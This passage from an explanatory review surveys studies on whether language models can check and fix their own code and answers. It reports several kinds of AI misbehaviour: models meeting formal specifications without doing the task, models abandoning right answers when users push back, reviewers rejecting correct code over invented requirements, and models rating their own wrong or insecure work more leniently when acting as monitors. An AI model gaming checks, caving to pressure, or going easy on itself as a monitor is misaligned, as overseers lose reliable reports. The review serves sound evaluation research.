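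A pair is also easier to judge than a single draft in one respect, because the judge knows that one of the two is bad. A reviewer that scores every good program 9 out of 10 and every bad one 8 would pick the better program in every pair, but it would approve every bad draft if the user accepts anything above 7. Scores do bunch together in practice. When Song and colleagues asked models to score their own maths answers from 1 to 10, the most common score from every model was 10. Accuracy on pairs is therefore most relevant to someone choosing between two versions of a program, and is a weaker guide to whether a reviewer would have objected to either version alone.

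### Writing a proof that the program is correct

A formal proof of correctness needs a specification of which inputs the program must accept and what it must return for them. For the list-splitting function, the specification might include the requirement that joining the parts in order gives back the original list.

Two benchmarks measure the three skills separately. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) has 189 problems in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) has 1,006 problems from programming-contest sites and uses Rust, a widely used programming language, with the proof tool Verus. In the proof task, the model receives a specification and a program that meets it, and only has to prove that they match. The table gives the scores of the strongest general-purpose model in each study, with one attempt per problem.

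| | Ye and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | OpenAI o3 | GPT-5.5 |
| Correct program | 72.6% | 97.5% |
| Correct specification | 52.3% | 57.2% |
| Accepted proof | 4.9% | 13.8% |

GPT-5.5 wrote almost every program correctly but proved fewer than one in seven correct. When it had to produce all three parts from a plain-language description, it solved 6.8% of the problems.

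The proof score measures how well a model writes proofs, not how well it judges programs. A programmer may see that a loop reaches every item in a list without knowing how to prove it in Lean. Proofs are also longer than programs. In the contest problems, the median reference proof has 94 lines and the median program has 33. The languages are unfamiliar to the models, too. GPT-5.5's score for writing the program fell from 97.5% to 77.4% when Xie and colleagues replaced the ordinary description with a more precise formal specification. One common error was copying number types that exist only in Verus specifications into the running code.

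Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the language in *ALGOVERI* by stating the same 77 textbook algorithms in three proof systems. With 15 rounds of repair, Gemini 3 Flash produced a satisfactory program and proof for 40% of them in Dafny (the most automated of the three), 25% in Verus and 8% in Lean. When a model fails to prove that code is correct, much of the difficulty therefore comes from the particular proof system.

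GPT-5.5 proved many more contest problems when it could use the proof checker's error messages to repair its proofs. On a subset of 200 problems, it had an accepted proof for 20.5% after ten independent attempts and 48.5% after ten rounds of repair. This is good evidence for giving a model feedback from a tool, but it doesn't show that rereading the draft would have helped, because the model didn't have to find the errors itself.

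Specifications are also hard to get right, as Wentworth expected. Xie and colleagues had experts review their specifications, but automatic tests still found 60 that would have accepted wrong results. One problem asks for the first and last position of a number in a sorted list, and its specification allowed the answer "−9 and −8". Zhao and colleagues cite a report of specification errors in 10% of the earlier Lean benchmark. They also found models meeting specifications without doing the required task, for example by assuming a contradiction, from which anything follows, or by proving a simpler algorithm than the one requested. Dafny accepted 56% of Gemini 3 Flash's solutions, which fell to the 40% above after a second model filtered out such cases.

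### How benchmark drafts differ from real ones

Most of this evidence comes from short, self-contained problems. The median program has 9 lines in the Lean benchmark and 33 in the contest one, and the problem description contains everything the program should do. A real change may involve a dozen files and depend on a remark earlier in the conversation. A reviewer could do well on the benchmarks and still miss a fault that spans two files, or misjudge what the user wanted.

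The share of wrong drafts is usually artificial too. A hypothetical reviewer that approves 90% of correct drafts and rejects 70% of wrong ones is 80% accurate on an even mix. Out of 1,000 such drafts, it rejects 350 wrong ones and 50 correct ones, so seven in eight of its rejections are justified. If the 1,000 drafts instead come from a writer that is right 95% of the time, it rejects 35 wrong ones and 95 correct ones, so only about a quarter of its rejections are justified.

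A judge may also solve the problem again instead of checking the draft. Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of maths problems and approves a proposed answer only if it matches its own. It approves 80% of the right answers and rejects nearly all of the wrong ones, since two wrong answers rarely match. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its verdicts are about 90% accurate, even though it never looked for errors in the draft. *Variation in Verification* (2025) checks for this by having a model read the judge's reasoning for signs that the judge worked out its own answer.

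Solving the problem again is a reasonable way to judge a draft, but it doesn't show the user what is wrong with it. It also works best when the draft comes from another source. A model that re-solves a problem it already got wrong may well repeat the mistake, and the matching answers then look like confirmation.

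## Experiments on asking a model to explain or recheck its own code

Since 2023, researchers have tested whether asking a model to explain or recheck its code helps it find mistakes it missed the first time. They have mainly done this by letting models revise their drafts and counting how many pass their tests before and after.

### Explaining the code line by line

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) adapted rubber duck debugging for models. The model writes a program, explains it line by line and compares the explanation with the request. If it decides that they don't match, it revises the program and repeats the process, up to ten times, though most successful runs end within three. The researchers put a few worked examples of each step in the prompt instead of training the models for this.

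One example uses SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The request is for customers who have both an order marked "On Road" and one marked "Shipped". The model's first query selects customers with an order in either status. The model's explanation of this query states the "or" condition, but the request requires both statuses, so the model revises the query. The second query selects single orders that have both statuses, which is impossible, so it returns an empty table. The third finds the customers for each status separately and keeps the names that appear in both groups.

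The explanation was enough to expose the first mistake. The empty table may have helped expose the second, because the procedure runs each query and shows the model up to two rows of the result. So the model sees some output as well as the query text, even though these SQL problems come without unit tests.

On Spider, a benchmark of such database questions, explanations raised the accuracy of OpenAI's Codex from 81.3% to 84.1%, and by 9% on the hardest questions. Chen and colleagues summarise the overall gain as 2–3%, but only Codex gained that much. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the open model StarCoder gained between 0.2 and 1.1 points. For GPT-3.5 and StarCoder, judging the query without explaining it helped just as much.

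The larger gains, of up to 12%, come from two benchmarks with unit tests. TransCoder has 560 C++ functions to translate into Python, with ten tests each. MBPP has 500 short Python problems with three tests each, and the model sees one of the three. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| | TransCoder: Codex | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | MBPP: Codex | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
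| First draft | 80.4 | 89.1 | 77.3 | 61.4 | 67.6 | 72.8 |
| Revised with test results | 91.6 | 92.7 | 88.8 | 69.4 | 72.2 | 80.6 |
| Revised with test results and explanation | 92.5 | 92.7 | 90.4 | 69.8 | 74.2 | 80.4 |
| Revised with explanation, without running the code | 83.9 | 89.1 | 78.0 | 64.4 | 68.2 | 76.0 |

Giving the model test results raised its score by 3.6 to 11.5 points. Having it explain the code as well changed the score by −0.2 to 2 points. When the code was not run, revising it with an explanation raised scores by 0 to 3.5 points, and the gain was not always due to the explanation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored the same on MBPP whether they explained their code or only judged it. Codex's MBPP score fell to 57.6% when it only judged its code, but rose to 64.4% when it explained it.

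The tests also keep the model from breaking correct programs. On TransCoder, the model revises only programs that have failed, and the same tests provide the feedback and decide the score, so revisions can raise the score but not lower it. A user who asks for a recheck without tests doesn't have this protection.

### Looking at real values

An explanation gives the model's account of what the code does. Programmers often find out what it does by adding print statements, which display the values of variables while the program runs. In *Leveraging Print Debugging to Improve Code Generation in Large Language Models*, Hu, Kuang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 do the same on problems from LeetCode, a practice site for programmers. When a draft failed a test, GPT-4 added print statements and received their output for that test. It then compared this output with its step-by-step account of what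 the test required.

The difference was clearest on the 39 medium problems. GPT-4's first drafts solved 6 of them. It solved 10 when given the details of a failed test, 9 when it also explained its code line by line, and 16 (41%) when it used print statements. On the 132 easy problems, first drafts solved 101, and GPT-4 solved 119 with explanations and 121 with print statements. It solved only two of the 40 hard problems with every method, mostly because it had misunderstood the problem or picked the wrong algorithm, and printed values don't help much with those errors.

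The printed values may not account for most of the improvement. GPT-4 solved 14 of the medium problems when it only explained the failed test case step by step, without the printed output, and 14 when it had only the printed output. Working through one concrete input may therefore be more useful than describing the code in general, but the evidence for this is a difference of only five problems out of 39.

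### Repairing a draft or writing a new one

Each round of repair uses computation that could have gone into new drafts. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares self-repair with generating the same total number of programs from scratch. In the paper's version of self-repair, the model writes several programs, and a test suite runs them. For each failing program, the model receives the error message or the failing input, explains what went wrong and writes a repaired version. Either method succeeds if at least one program passes the tests.

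On 300 problems from APPS, a collection of interview and contest problems, whether repair helped GPT-4 depended on how many drafts it started with and how many times it repaired each one. With ten drafts and one repair for each, up to 20 programs in all, its success rate was 1.05 times that of 20 new drafts. With two drafts and ten repairs for each, it was 0.97 times that of the same number of new drafts. GPT-4's best result was 8% above new drafts, while GPT-3.5 gained only slightly on the same problems, and only when it began with many drafts. These comparisons count programs and leave out the text of the explanations, but the overall pattern was the same when the researchers counted all generated text.

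In the experiments, repairs tended to succeed on the same problems as new drafts, which makes it hard to predict which method will do better. Adding first drafts helped more reliably than adding repairs, probably because it raised the chance that one draft was nearly right. A user without tests can't apply either method in this form, since they have no way to tell which of 20 programs passes.

Olausson and colleagues then tested whether poor explanations of the faults were limiting repair. Weaker models repaired more programs when a stronger model wrote the explanations. To test GPT-4, the researchers had 16 people explain the faults in 40 failing programs, with two explanations per program, and GPT-4 attempted 25 repairs from each explanation. The share of repairs that passed was 33.3% with GPT-4's own explanations and 52.6% with the human ones. On contest problems, the rates were 3.7% and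 14.7%.

GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the participants. The participants sometimes said that they were unsure, and GPT-4 never did. This is fairly direct evidence against the idea that models find faults more easily than they write code. GPT-4 already knew that the program was wrong and had an error message or a failing input, and it could still use a good diagnosis more often than it could produce one. (It is also a 2023 model.)

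### Rechecking without outside feedback

In most of these experiments, the model is told when its program has failed. For example, in *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (2024), Dou, Jia and colleagues gave models a list of common bug types and the error messages from their incorrect programs, and reported a 29.2% higher pass rate after two rounds of critique and correction. A user who asks "is this correct?" usually can't supply that information, and the code may well be correct already.

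Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether models can correct their own answers to maths and general questions, rather than code. The model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by about one point on GSM8K, but from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, so asking the model to review its answer nudges it towards a different option.

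When the researchers used the answer key to stop the review as soon as an answer was right, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Earlier papers had reported similar gains with this method, and the gains disappeared without the key. The key keeps the model from spoiling answers that are already right. Without it, by the break-even rule from the first section, GPT-4, which starts with 95.5% of answers right, has to fix wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoils right ones to improve its score.

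Some other reported gains came from a poor first request. An earlier paper had reported that self-correction, using seven model calls, raised the score on a writing task with fixed constraints from 44% to 67%. However, the review prompt described the task more fully than the original prompt did. When Huang and colleagues wrote a better original prompt, a single call scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%. This suggests that a coding requirement such as "handle empty lists" belongs in the first request. If it first appears in a follow-up question, the improvement may come entirely from the added requirement rather than from the review.

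In one comparison on maths problems, rechecking was less accurate than independent answers when both used nine responses per problem. Three instances of GPT-3.5 debating each problem scored 83.0%, while a majority vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews research up to May 2024. It finds no reliable evidence that models improve their answers from their own prompted feedback alone, except on tasks that suit this unusually well, such as tasks whose answers split into parts the model can check separately. Correction worked where reliable outside feedback was available, and the review counts Self-Debugging as an example because it runs the code. Chen and colleagues' small gains without running code don't fit this conclusion neatly, but they were uneven. GPT-4 gained 3.2 points on MBPP and 0.7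 on TransCoder.

These results describe models from 2024 and earlier. Newer reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) had one of them, OpenAI's o3-mini, correct its reasoning on programming tasks, once with hints about the type of problem in that reasoning and once without. Each time, the model solved one of the 26 tasks it had previously failed. The paper still calls self-correction effective because the written reasoning became more disciplined, but it made little difference to whether the code worked.

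Stronger models also gained less from retries in *SymCode* (2025), where models wrote and ran programs to solve maths problems and tried again after a failure. The weakest coder, whose first programs failed on over 28% of the problems, gained the most. *ReflexiCoder* (2026) instead trains a model to correct its code without running it.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) accepts that newer models may change the size of the 2023 effect. It also argues that a critique from a second model call isn't external evidence just because the call was separate. The model is still drawing conclusions from much the same material, whereas a failed test adds an observation.

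### How the request changes the verdict

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, studied what happens when the review request asks for more than a verdict. They used HumanEval (164 small Python problems), MBPP and QuixBugs (classic algorithms with a known defect in each). For each of more than 700 tasks they had one correct program and one faulty one. Five models judged each program by reading alone, with three versions of the request:

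- Verdict only: does the code meet the requirement, yes or no?
- Verdict, then a short explanation.
- Verdict, then, if the answer was no, an explanation and a corrected program.

The table shows the percentage of correct programs that each model rejected, with the three versions in that order.

| | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 / 58.5 / 73.2 | 35.9 / 74.1 / 87.9 | 35.0 / 45.0 / 60.0 |
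| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 / 23.2 / 34.1 | 34.7 / 35.1 / 39.6 | 25.0 / 22.5 / 32.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 / 34.1 / 36.0 | 58.5 / 55.7 / 62.3 | 40.0 / 40.0 / 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 / 86.6 / 84.1 | 74.7 / 91.9 / 88.2 | 52.5 / 87.5 / 77.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9 / 31.1 / 48.8 | 60.9 / 47.8 / 74.3 | 40.0 / 32.5 / 62.5 |

Every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs on every benchmark, even when given only the bare question. The longest request increased false rejections in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Asking for an explanation but not a fix had mixed effects, and it made Mistral reject fewer correct programs.

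The stricter verdicts caught more faults, but the gain was small compared with the number of additional correct programs rejected. Claude accepted 2.4% of the faulty HumanEval programs with the bare question and 0.6% with the longest request. The rate also fell for most other combinations of model and benchmark, though Llama on QuixBugs was an exception. On HumanEval, GPT-4o accepted four fewer faulty programs with the longest request than with the bare question, but rejected 77 more correct ones. At these rates, if 95 of 100 drafts were correct, GPT-4o would reject about 5 faulty drafts in either case, along with about 25 correct drafts after the bare question or about 70 after the longest request.

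Jin and Chen believe that asking for explanations and fixes pushes the model towards looking for faults. The order of the answer supports this, because the model gives its verdict before it writes the explanation, so only the request for an explanation could have affected the verdict. The longest request may also favour "no" because only that answer leaves the model anything more to do. Both points are inferences, since the experiment didn't vary the order. The results aren't evidence against asking for reasoning first, and Jin and Chen cite earlier work in which models judged code better when they analysed it before giving a verdict.

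The reasons given for rejecting correct programs were often weak. Of 4,190 explanations, 48% were claims that the logic was wrong, often without an input that would show it. Another 14% relied on a requirement that was not in the task, 13% were claims of a mistake at a boundary (such as "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to"), and 12% were based on a misreading of the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

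Some of these rejections may be reasonable because, as Jin and Chen acknowledge, a benchmark's correct program may implement only one of several sensible readings of the task. With the bare question, all five models rejected more correct programs on MBPP than on HumanEval. One possible reason is that MBPP's descriptions probably leave out more detail. In later versions of the two benchmarks, Dou and colleagues counted an average of 49 tokens per description for MBPP and 131 for HumanEval. The programs came from the benchmarks, not the models, so the rates don't include any leniency a model might show towards its own code.

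Jin and Chen also had GPT-4o check whether each explanation supported its verdict. GPT-4o's own explanations failed this check for 11 of 328 HumanEval programs with the second request and 17 with the longest. Claude's failed for 60 of roughly 1,000 MBPP programs with the second request and 89 with the longest, while Gemini's failures fell from 141 to 97. When GPT-4o contradicted itself, it nearly always rejected code that its explanation described as fine. Gemini mostly approved code and then listed faults in it, which a user who reads only the verdict would miss.

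When models rightly rejected faulty code, their explanations gave the correct symptom in 91% to 100% of cases, but the correct type of bug in only 38% to 75%. The models' diagnoses were probably better than the second range suggests. In one example, a digit-counting function looped until a number reached 12 instead of 0. The model explained that the loop should continue until 0, which is the correct fix, but the researchers counted the bug type as a mismatch because the model called it "missing logic" instead of a wrong value.

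To reduce false rejections, Jin and Chen use a filter that tests the model's suggested fix. The filter acts only when the model rejects a program and supplies a corrected one. It runs both programs on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description. If both pass and behave alike, or if only the original passes, the filter overturns the rejection. If only the fix passes, the rejection stands. If both fail, the model can judge the original again, up to twice, with the failed tests shown to it.

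Averaged over the five models, the filter cut false rejections from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. In most cases it also let through slightly more faulty programs. However, the filter uses the benchmark's own tests, which the correct programs should pass. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns about this kind of experiment because its results don't carry over to a system that lacks the same feedback. A user who already had such tests could run them on the draft without asking for a review. A filter that used only the generated tests would be more useful, but its false rejection rate could be quite different.

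### "Are you sure?"

Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, studied follow-up questions that contain no information about the task. In their FlipFlop experiment, ten models answered questions with a fixed set of possible answers, on subjects such as science, logical fallacies and legal texts. A simulated user then challenged the answer, whether or not it was right. Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by an average of 17%. The wording made a large difference:

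| Challenge | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers changed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21.4% | 30.6% | −7.2 |
| "Are you sure?" | 24.8% | 36.4% | −8.1 |
| The user claims a PhD and disagrees | 43.9% | 57.8% | −17.9 |
| The user's teacher said it was wrong | 52.2% | 64.2% | −22.8 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4% | 68.9% | −22.9 |

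Every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so a change was some evidence that the first answer was wrong. Accuracy still fell because there were more right answers to lose. GPT-4 was right 88% of the time at first, then changed 10% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, that is about 92 right ones lost and 35 wrong ones changed, some of them to another wrong answer. So when GPT-4 changed an answer, the first answer had been right nearly three times out of four.

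The experiment did not include code, and the models gave short answers, with a median of ten words in the first round. All ten models date from 2023 or earlier, so these rates don't indicate how often a current model gives way. In Jin and Chen's results, however, the wording of a request still changed the verdicts of a model as recent as Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that gives way over a program may also rewrite a dozen lines, leaving the user with a new draft to check, whereas a changed answer to a multiple-choice question is easy to notice.

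Milder wording in a review prompt can reduce the loss of accuracy. Huang and colleagues tried three review prompts with GPT-4-Turbo on 200 maths questions, and none raised accuracy. After one review, accuracy fell from 91.5% to 88.0% when the prompt asked for any serious problems, to 90.0% when it asked whether the answer was correct and what was wrong with it, and to 91.0% when it asked the model to verify the answer and explain. The last two results differ by only two questions, so their order means little.

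### Questions with answers the user can check

If a user asks "are you sure?" or "is this correct?", the model gives an opinion that the user can't check without reviewing the code themselves. A leading question such as "this looks right, doesn't it?" probably invites the model to agree, just as "I don't think so" invites it to back down. Asking the model to find the problems and return a corrected version assumes that there are problems. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) uses almost the same wording for its unguided reviews, which is reasonable because its programs are faulty. It mainly studies what happens when code models obey incorrect repair instructions, and it reports that this can damage the code beyond recovery. Users who guess where a bug is might do better to tell the model that they are guessing.

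Other questions produce something the user can test. For the list-splitting function, a user could ask: "Give an input where this returns the wrong result, with what it returns and what it should return. If you can't find one, say so." If the function is correct and the model invents a fault, running the function on that input will usually show that the fault isn't real. Jin and Chen similarly recommend asking the reviewer to quote the requirement that the code breaks and give a concrete input and output, but they did not test this.

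A user can also ask for a trace: "Go through the function with 10 items and 3 parts, and give the value of every variable." Chen and colleagues tested traces that the model wrote without running anything. On MBPP, these traces scored 0.4 to 1.8 points higher than line-by-line explanations for all three models tested. But when real test results were available on TransCoder, adding a trace lowered Codex's score from 91.6% to 87.9%. A model's trace is only a prediction, so the user should compare it with what the code prints.

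The case for these questions is partly an inference, because none of these experiments compared them with "is this correct?" on the same drafts. It is based on the small gain Hu and colleagues found from working through a failed case, and on how often the models Jin and Chen tested rejected correct code without a counterexample.

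## Experiments that move the same reviewer out of the original conversation

A user can have the same model check the same draft by asking a follow-up question or by opening a new chat. To find out whether the original conversation affects the result, researchers keep the model and the draft the same and change only where the draft appears. They can do this because chat software labels each message it sends to a model as either the user's or the model's. When a user asks a follow-up question, the draft is in a message labeled as the model's. In a new chat, the user pastes the draft into their own message, so nothing in the format suggests that the model wrote it.

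### Rating code patches in three places

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, ran this experiment with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For the code test, the models wrote patches (changes to existing code) for problems from SWE-bench, a collection of issues reported in real software projects, and rated the correctness of each patch out of 10. The researchers chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be common, and used SWE-bench's tests to determine which patches were right. The models gave their ratings in three settings:

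- Same turn: the user asks for a patch and a rating, and the model gives both in one answer.
- Later turn: the patch is in an earlier message from the model, and the user then asks for a rating.
- New context: the user's message contains the problem and the patch, without naming the patch's author.

The researchers compared the settings by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three right patches get 9, 8 and 6, and two wrong ones get 7 and 3. The right patch has the higher rating in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random ratings would give 0.5 on average. If every rating went up by a point, the AUROC would stay the same, because the order would not change. But if only the wrong patches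 gained two points, to 9 and 5, it would fall to about 0.58.

The AUROC was 0.99 in the new context, 0.89 in the same turn and 0.92 in a later turn. Ignoring ties, the wrong patch scored higher in about 1 of every 100 pairs in the new context, 11 in the same turn and 8 in a later turn.

The AUROC fell because the model's ratings of wrong patches rose more than its ratings of right ones when it rated them in the original conversation. A reviewer with this bias flags fewer wrong drafts, which lowers its fix rate in the break-even rule, but it prevents few false alarms on right drafts.

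Two results suggest that the gap in ratings between the formats did not arise just because the new-context prompt sounded harsher. Khullar and colleagues tried several wordings of that prompt, such as "judge this fairly", and the ratings hardly changed. They also had models rate other models' patches in the same formats, inserting each patch into the conversation as if the reviewer had written it. A harsher prompt should produce the gap no matter which model wrote the code, but for code correctness the gap often disappeared when the patch came from another model.

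Tests on other models' code understate the problem. The AUROC for patches from another model was 0.99 in both the same turn and a later turn. A developer who tested a follow-up question on a fixed set of such patches would expect 0.99 but get 0.89 or 0.92 when the model reviewed its own work.

The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its exact size. According to the paper's text, Claude Sonnet 4 was the reviewer in this comparison, but according to the plot's caption, GPT-5 rated its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's. If the caption is right, the reviewer changed along with the authorship, which may explain some of the difference. The comparison between the new context and the follow-up formats doesn't have this problem. An AUROC of 0.99 is also surprisingly high for static review, given how often the models tested by Jin and Chen rejected correct programs. A reader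 commenting on *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves*, the researchers' online summary of the study, points out that almost all the other models rated GPT-5's patches slightly lower on average than those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano. The reader wonders whether models are just poor judges in this setup.

Varying how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the security of code had no consistent effect on the bias. The models tended to underrate the risk of their own insecure code and unsafe computer actions when they rated them in the original conversation. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the study, reports a similar bias on ethics dilemmas and factual questions. All these conversations were short and simple, so the bias could be larger or smaller after hours of work on one program.

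### Authorship labels and the model's own style

Telling the model who wrote the patch made little difference to its ratings. Khullar and colleagues showed models insecure patches in a new context and attributed them to the model itself, to another model, or to no one. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other.

Experiments outside code have found clearer effects of labels. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges scored identical items 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on average when the items were labelled as their own instead of another's, regardless of who had made them. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often on average when the prompt attributed a counterargument to the model itself. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports that models were far more likely to adopt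 a position on a moral dilemma when the prompt presented it as their own past judgement, though the effect was much smaller in newer models. The half-point range in the code experiment is consistent with a small effect of this kind, and users lose nothing by leaving the author's name out of a review request.

A model might also be lenient because it favours the way its own code is written. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested for this self-preference in summaries of news articles. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 compared pairs of summaries without being told who wrote them, and tended to favour their own. GPT-4 could also tell its own summaries from those of people and other models with 73.5% accuracy. Further training that made GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 better at recognising their own summaries also strengthened their preference for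 them, roughly linearly. When the researchers labelled each summary in a pair with the other's author, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came to favour the one labelled as theirs, but only on one of the two collections of articles.

Self-preference is a model's tendency to choose its own text over others, which can be justified if its text is better. Self-attribution bias changes how the model rates a single text depending on where that text appears. Starting a new conversation removes self-attribution bias but not self-preference, because the draft keeps the same style wherever the user pastes it.

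Self-preference may be weaker than it first appeared. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) looked at questions where the judge's own answer was wrong or worse than the alternative. A judge that votes for its own answer on such a question may be biased, or it may find the question too hard to judge. So they replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one from another model and checked whether the judge voted for that too. On reading questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 33.5% chance of being the better choice, 7.6 points lower than the chance it gave other models' wrong answers. Across nine datasets, including one of Python problems, only about half of the earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant.

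The code ratings from Khullar and colleagues fit this result. In a new context, the models rated their own patches about as strictly as patches by other models. How strict a model is in general may matter more than whether it wrote the work. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three AI agents reviewed one another's research papers, and the main pattern was that one agent scored every paper low and another scored every paper high.

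### The self-correction blind spot

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models correct an identical error when it appears in their own message and when it appears in the user's. In the simplest case, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the wrong answer is 3. In one version, the model's own reply begins with the wrong answer, and the model continues from there. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies to it. If the model gives the right answer only in the second version, it had the knowledge to correct the error in the first.

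Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's message) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

A model that recovers from 20% of errors in its own message and 80% of the same errors in the user's message has a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering was 64.5%. The table shows how often, on average, these models reached the right answer. The trivial questions and the school maths problems contain planted errors, and the harder maths problems contain errors that language models made.

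| | Trivial questions | School maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the model's own message | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Error in the user's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |
| Error in the model's own message, followed by "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |

The tests did not include code, but the blind spot was about as large on logic and object-tracking puzzles, averaging 62.8%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

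Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In the usual collections of example answers for non-reasoning models, the typical answer contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "hmm", because people write and prefer polished answers. In two collections written by reasoning models, the median number of these words per answer is 30 and 170. Reasoning models had a small or even negative blind spot. Further training on 5,306 answers from a collection written by reasoning models reduced the blind spot of Llama 3.1 8B by 76.0%. On school maths, the share of errors in its own message that the model recovered from rose from 1.9% to 36.3%.

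In Tsui's test, adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. This condition is the closest to a follow-up question, since it makes the model look at its answer again. However, every answer in the test was wrong, so a change could only help. Laban and colleagues tried a similar prompt, "Are you sure?", on both right and wrong answers, and accuracy fell because the models abandoned so many right ones. Tsui's result therefore shows that a short prompt can get a model to use what it knows, but not how many correct drafts the same prompt would spoil.

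In another test, Tsui changed the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. He took the average difference between the activations for errors in the two positions and subtracted it while the model was processing an error in its own message. On school maths, this raised the share of errors Llama 3.1 8B recovered from from 1.9% to 25.8%, while subtracting a random change of the same size had no effect. The model's internal record of whose message it is reading appears to be one cause of the blind spot. It isn't the only cause, because adding "Wait" also led to many more corrections but hardly changed this record.

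The blind spot mattered much less for errors the models had made themselves. Tsui collected wrong answers that three models had given to maths and factual questions, and moved them into the user's message. The models then corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, compared with none when they first answered, since only wrong answers were collected. Many of the remaining errors probably persisted because the model lacked the knowledge to answer correctly. The result covers only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but it is a reason not to read 64.5% as the share of missed bugs that a new chat would reveal.

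### Planted errors in code and documents

Song tested whole reviews rather than ratings or spontaneous corrections. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Each of these 30 artifacts then received five planted errors, 150 in total. For example, a function meant to count business days excluded Sundays but not Saturdays. The same model reviewed every artifact three times under each of four conditions. The table gives the averages in percent.

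| Reviewer | What the reviewer gets | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh instance | Artifact only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 | 40.7 |
| Same conversation, one review | Full history | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 | 37.0 |
| Fresh instance with request | Artifact and original prompt | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 | 34.1 |
| Same conversation, second review | Full history and first review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 | 31.9 |

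The fresh instance did clearly better than the second review in the same conversation (p = 0.004), but not clearly better than a single review (p = 0.26). The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two conditions were equally good.

The first version of the paper claimed that the fresh instance beat all three alternatives. Song later rechecked the records and found that 92% of the fault descriptions in the third run of the single review appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song could not confirm that these descriptions were unedited model output, and excluded the run. Its F1 was 19.4%, compared with 25.7% and 28.6% in the other two runs, so excluding it raised the single review's average. With the run included, the fresh instance would have had a statistically significant advantage over the single review (p = 0.043). The remaining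 records also lack the model's raw output, and Song describes them as unverified.

The scores also varied a lot between runs. The fresh instance scored 37.2% in the first run, 25.0% in the second and 23.7% in the third. In the third run, it scored about the same as the second same-conversation review (23.9%).

The automatic matching adds more uncertainty. It depends partly on shared keywords, and the descriptions of the planted errors are in Korean. The same-conversation reviewers wrote in Korean and the fresh instances in English, so the fresh instances may have received too little credit. But the model may also review better in English, so Song can't tell which side the language difference favoured.

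Even the robust result, the poor second review, has more than one possible explanation. Song attributes it to the influence of the earlier conversation. But a reviewer that can see its first list of faults may look for new ones and leave out those it already reported, which would lower its score without any bias towards its own work. Song did not track individual errors between reviews, so the cause is still unclear.

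### Why the effect is strong in two studies and weak in the third

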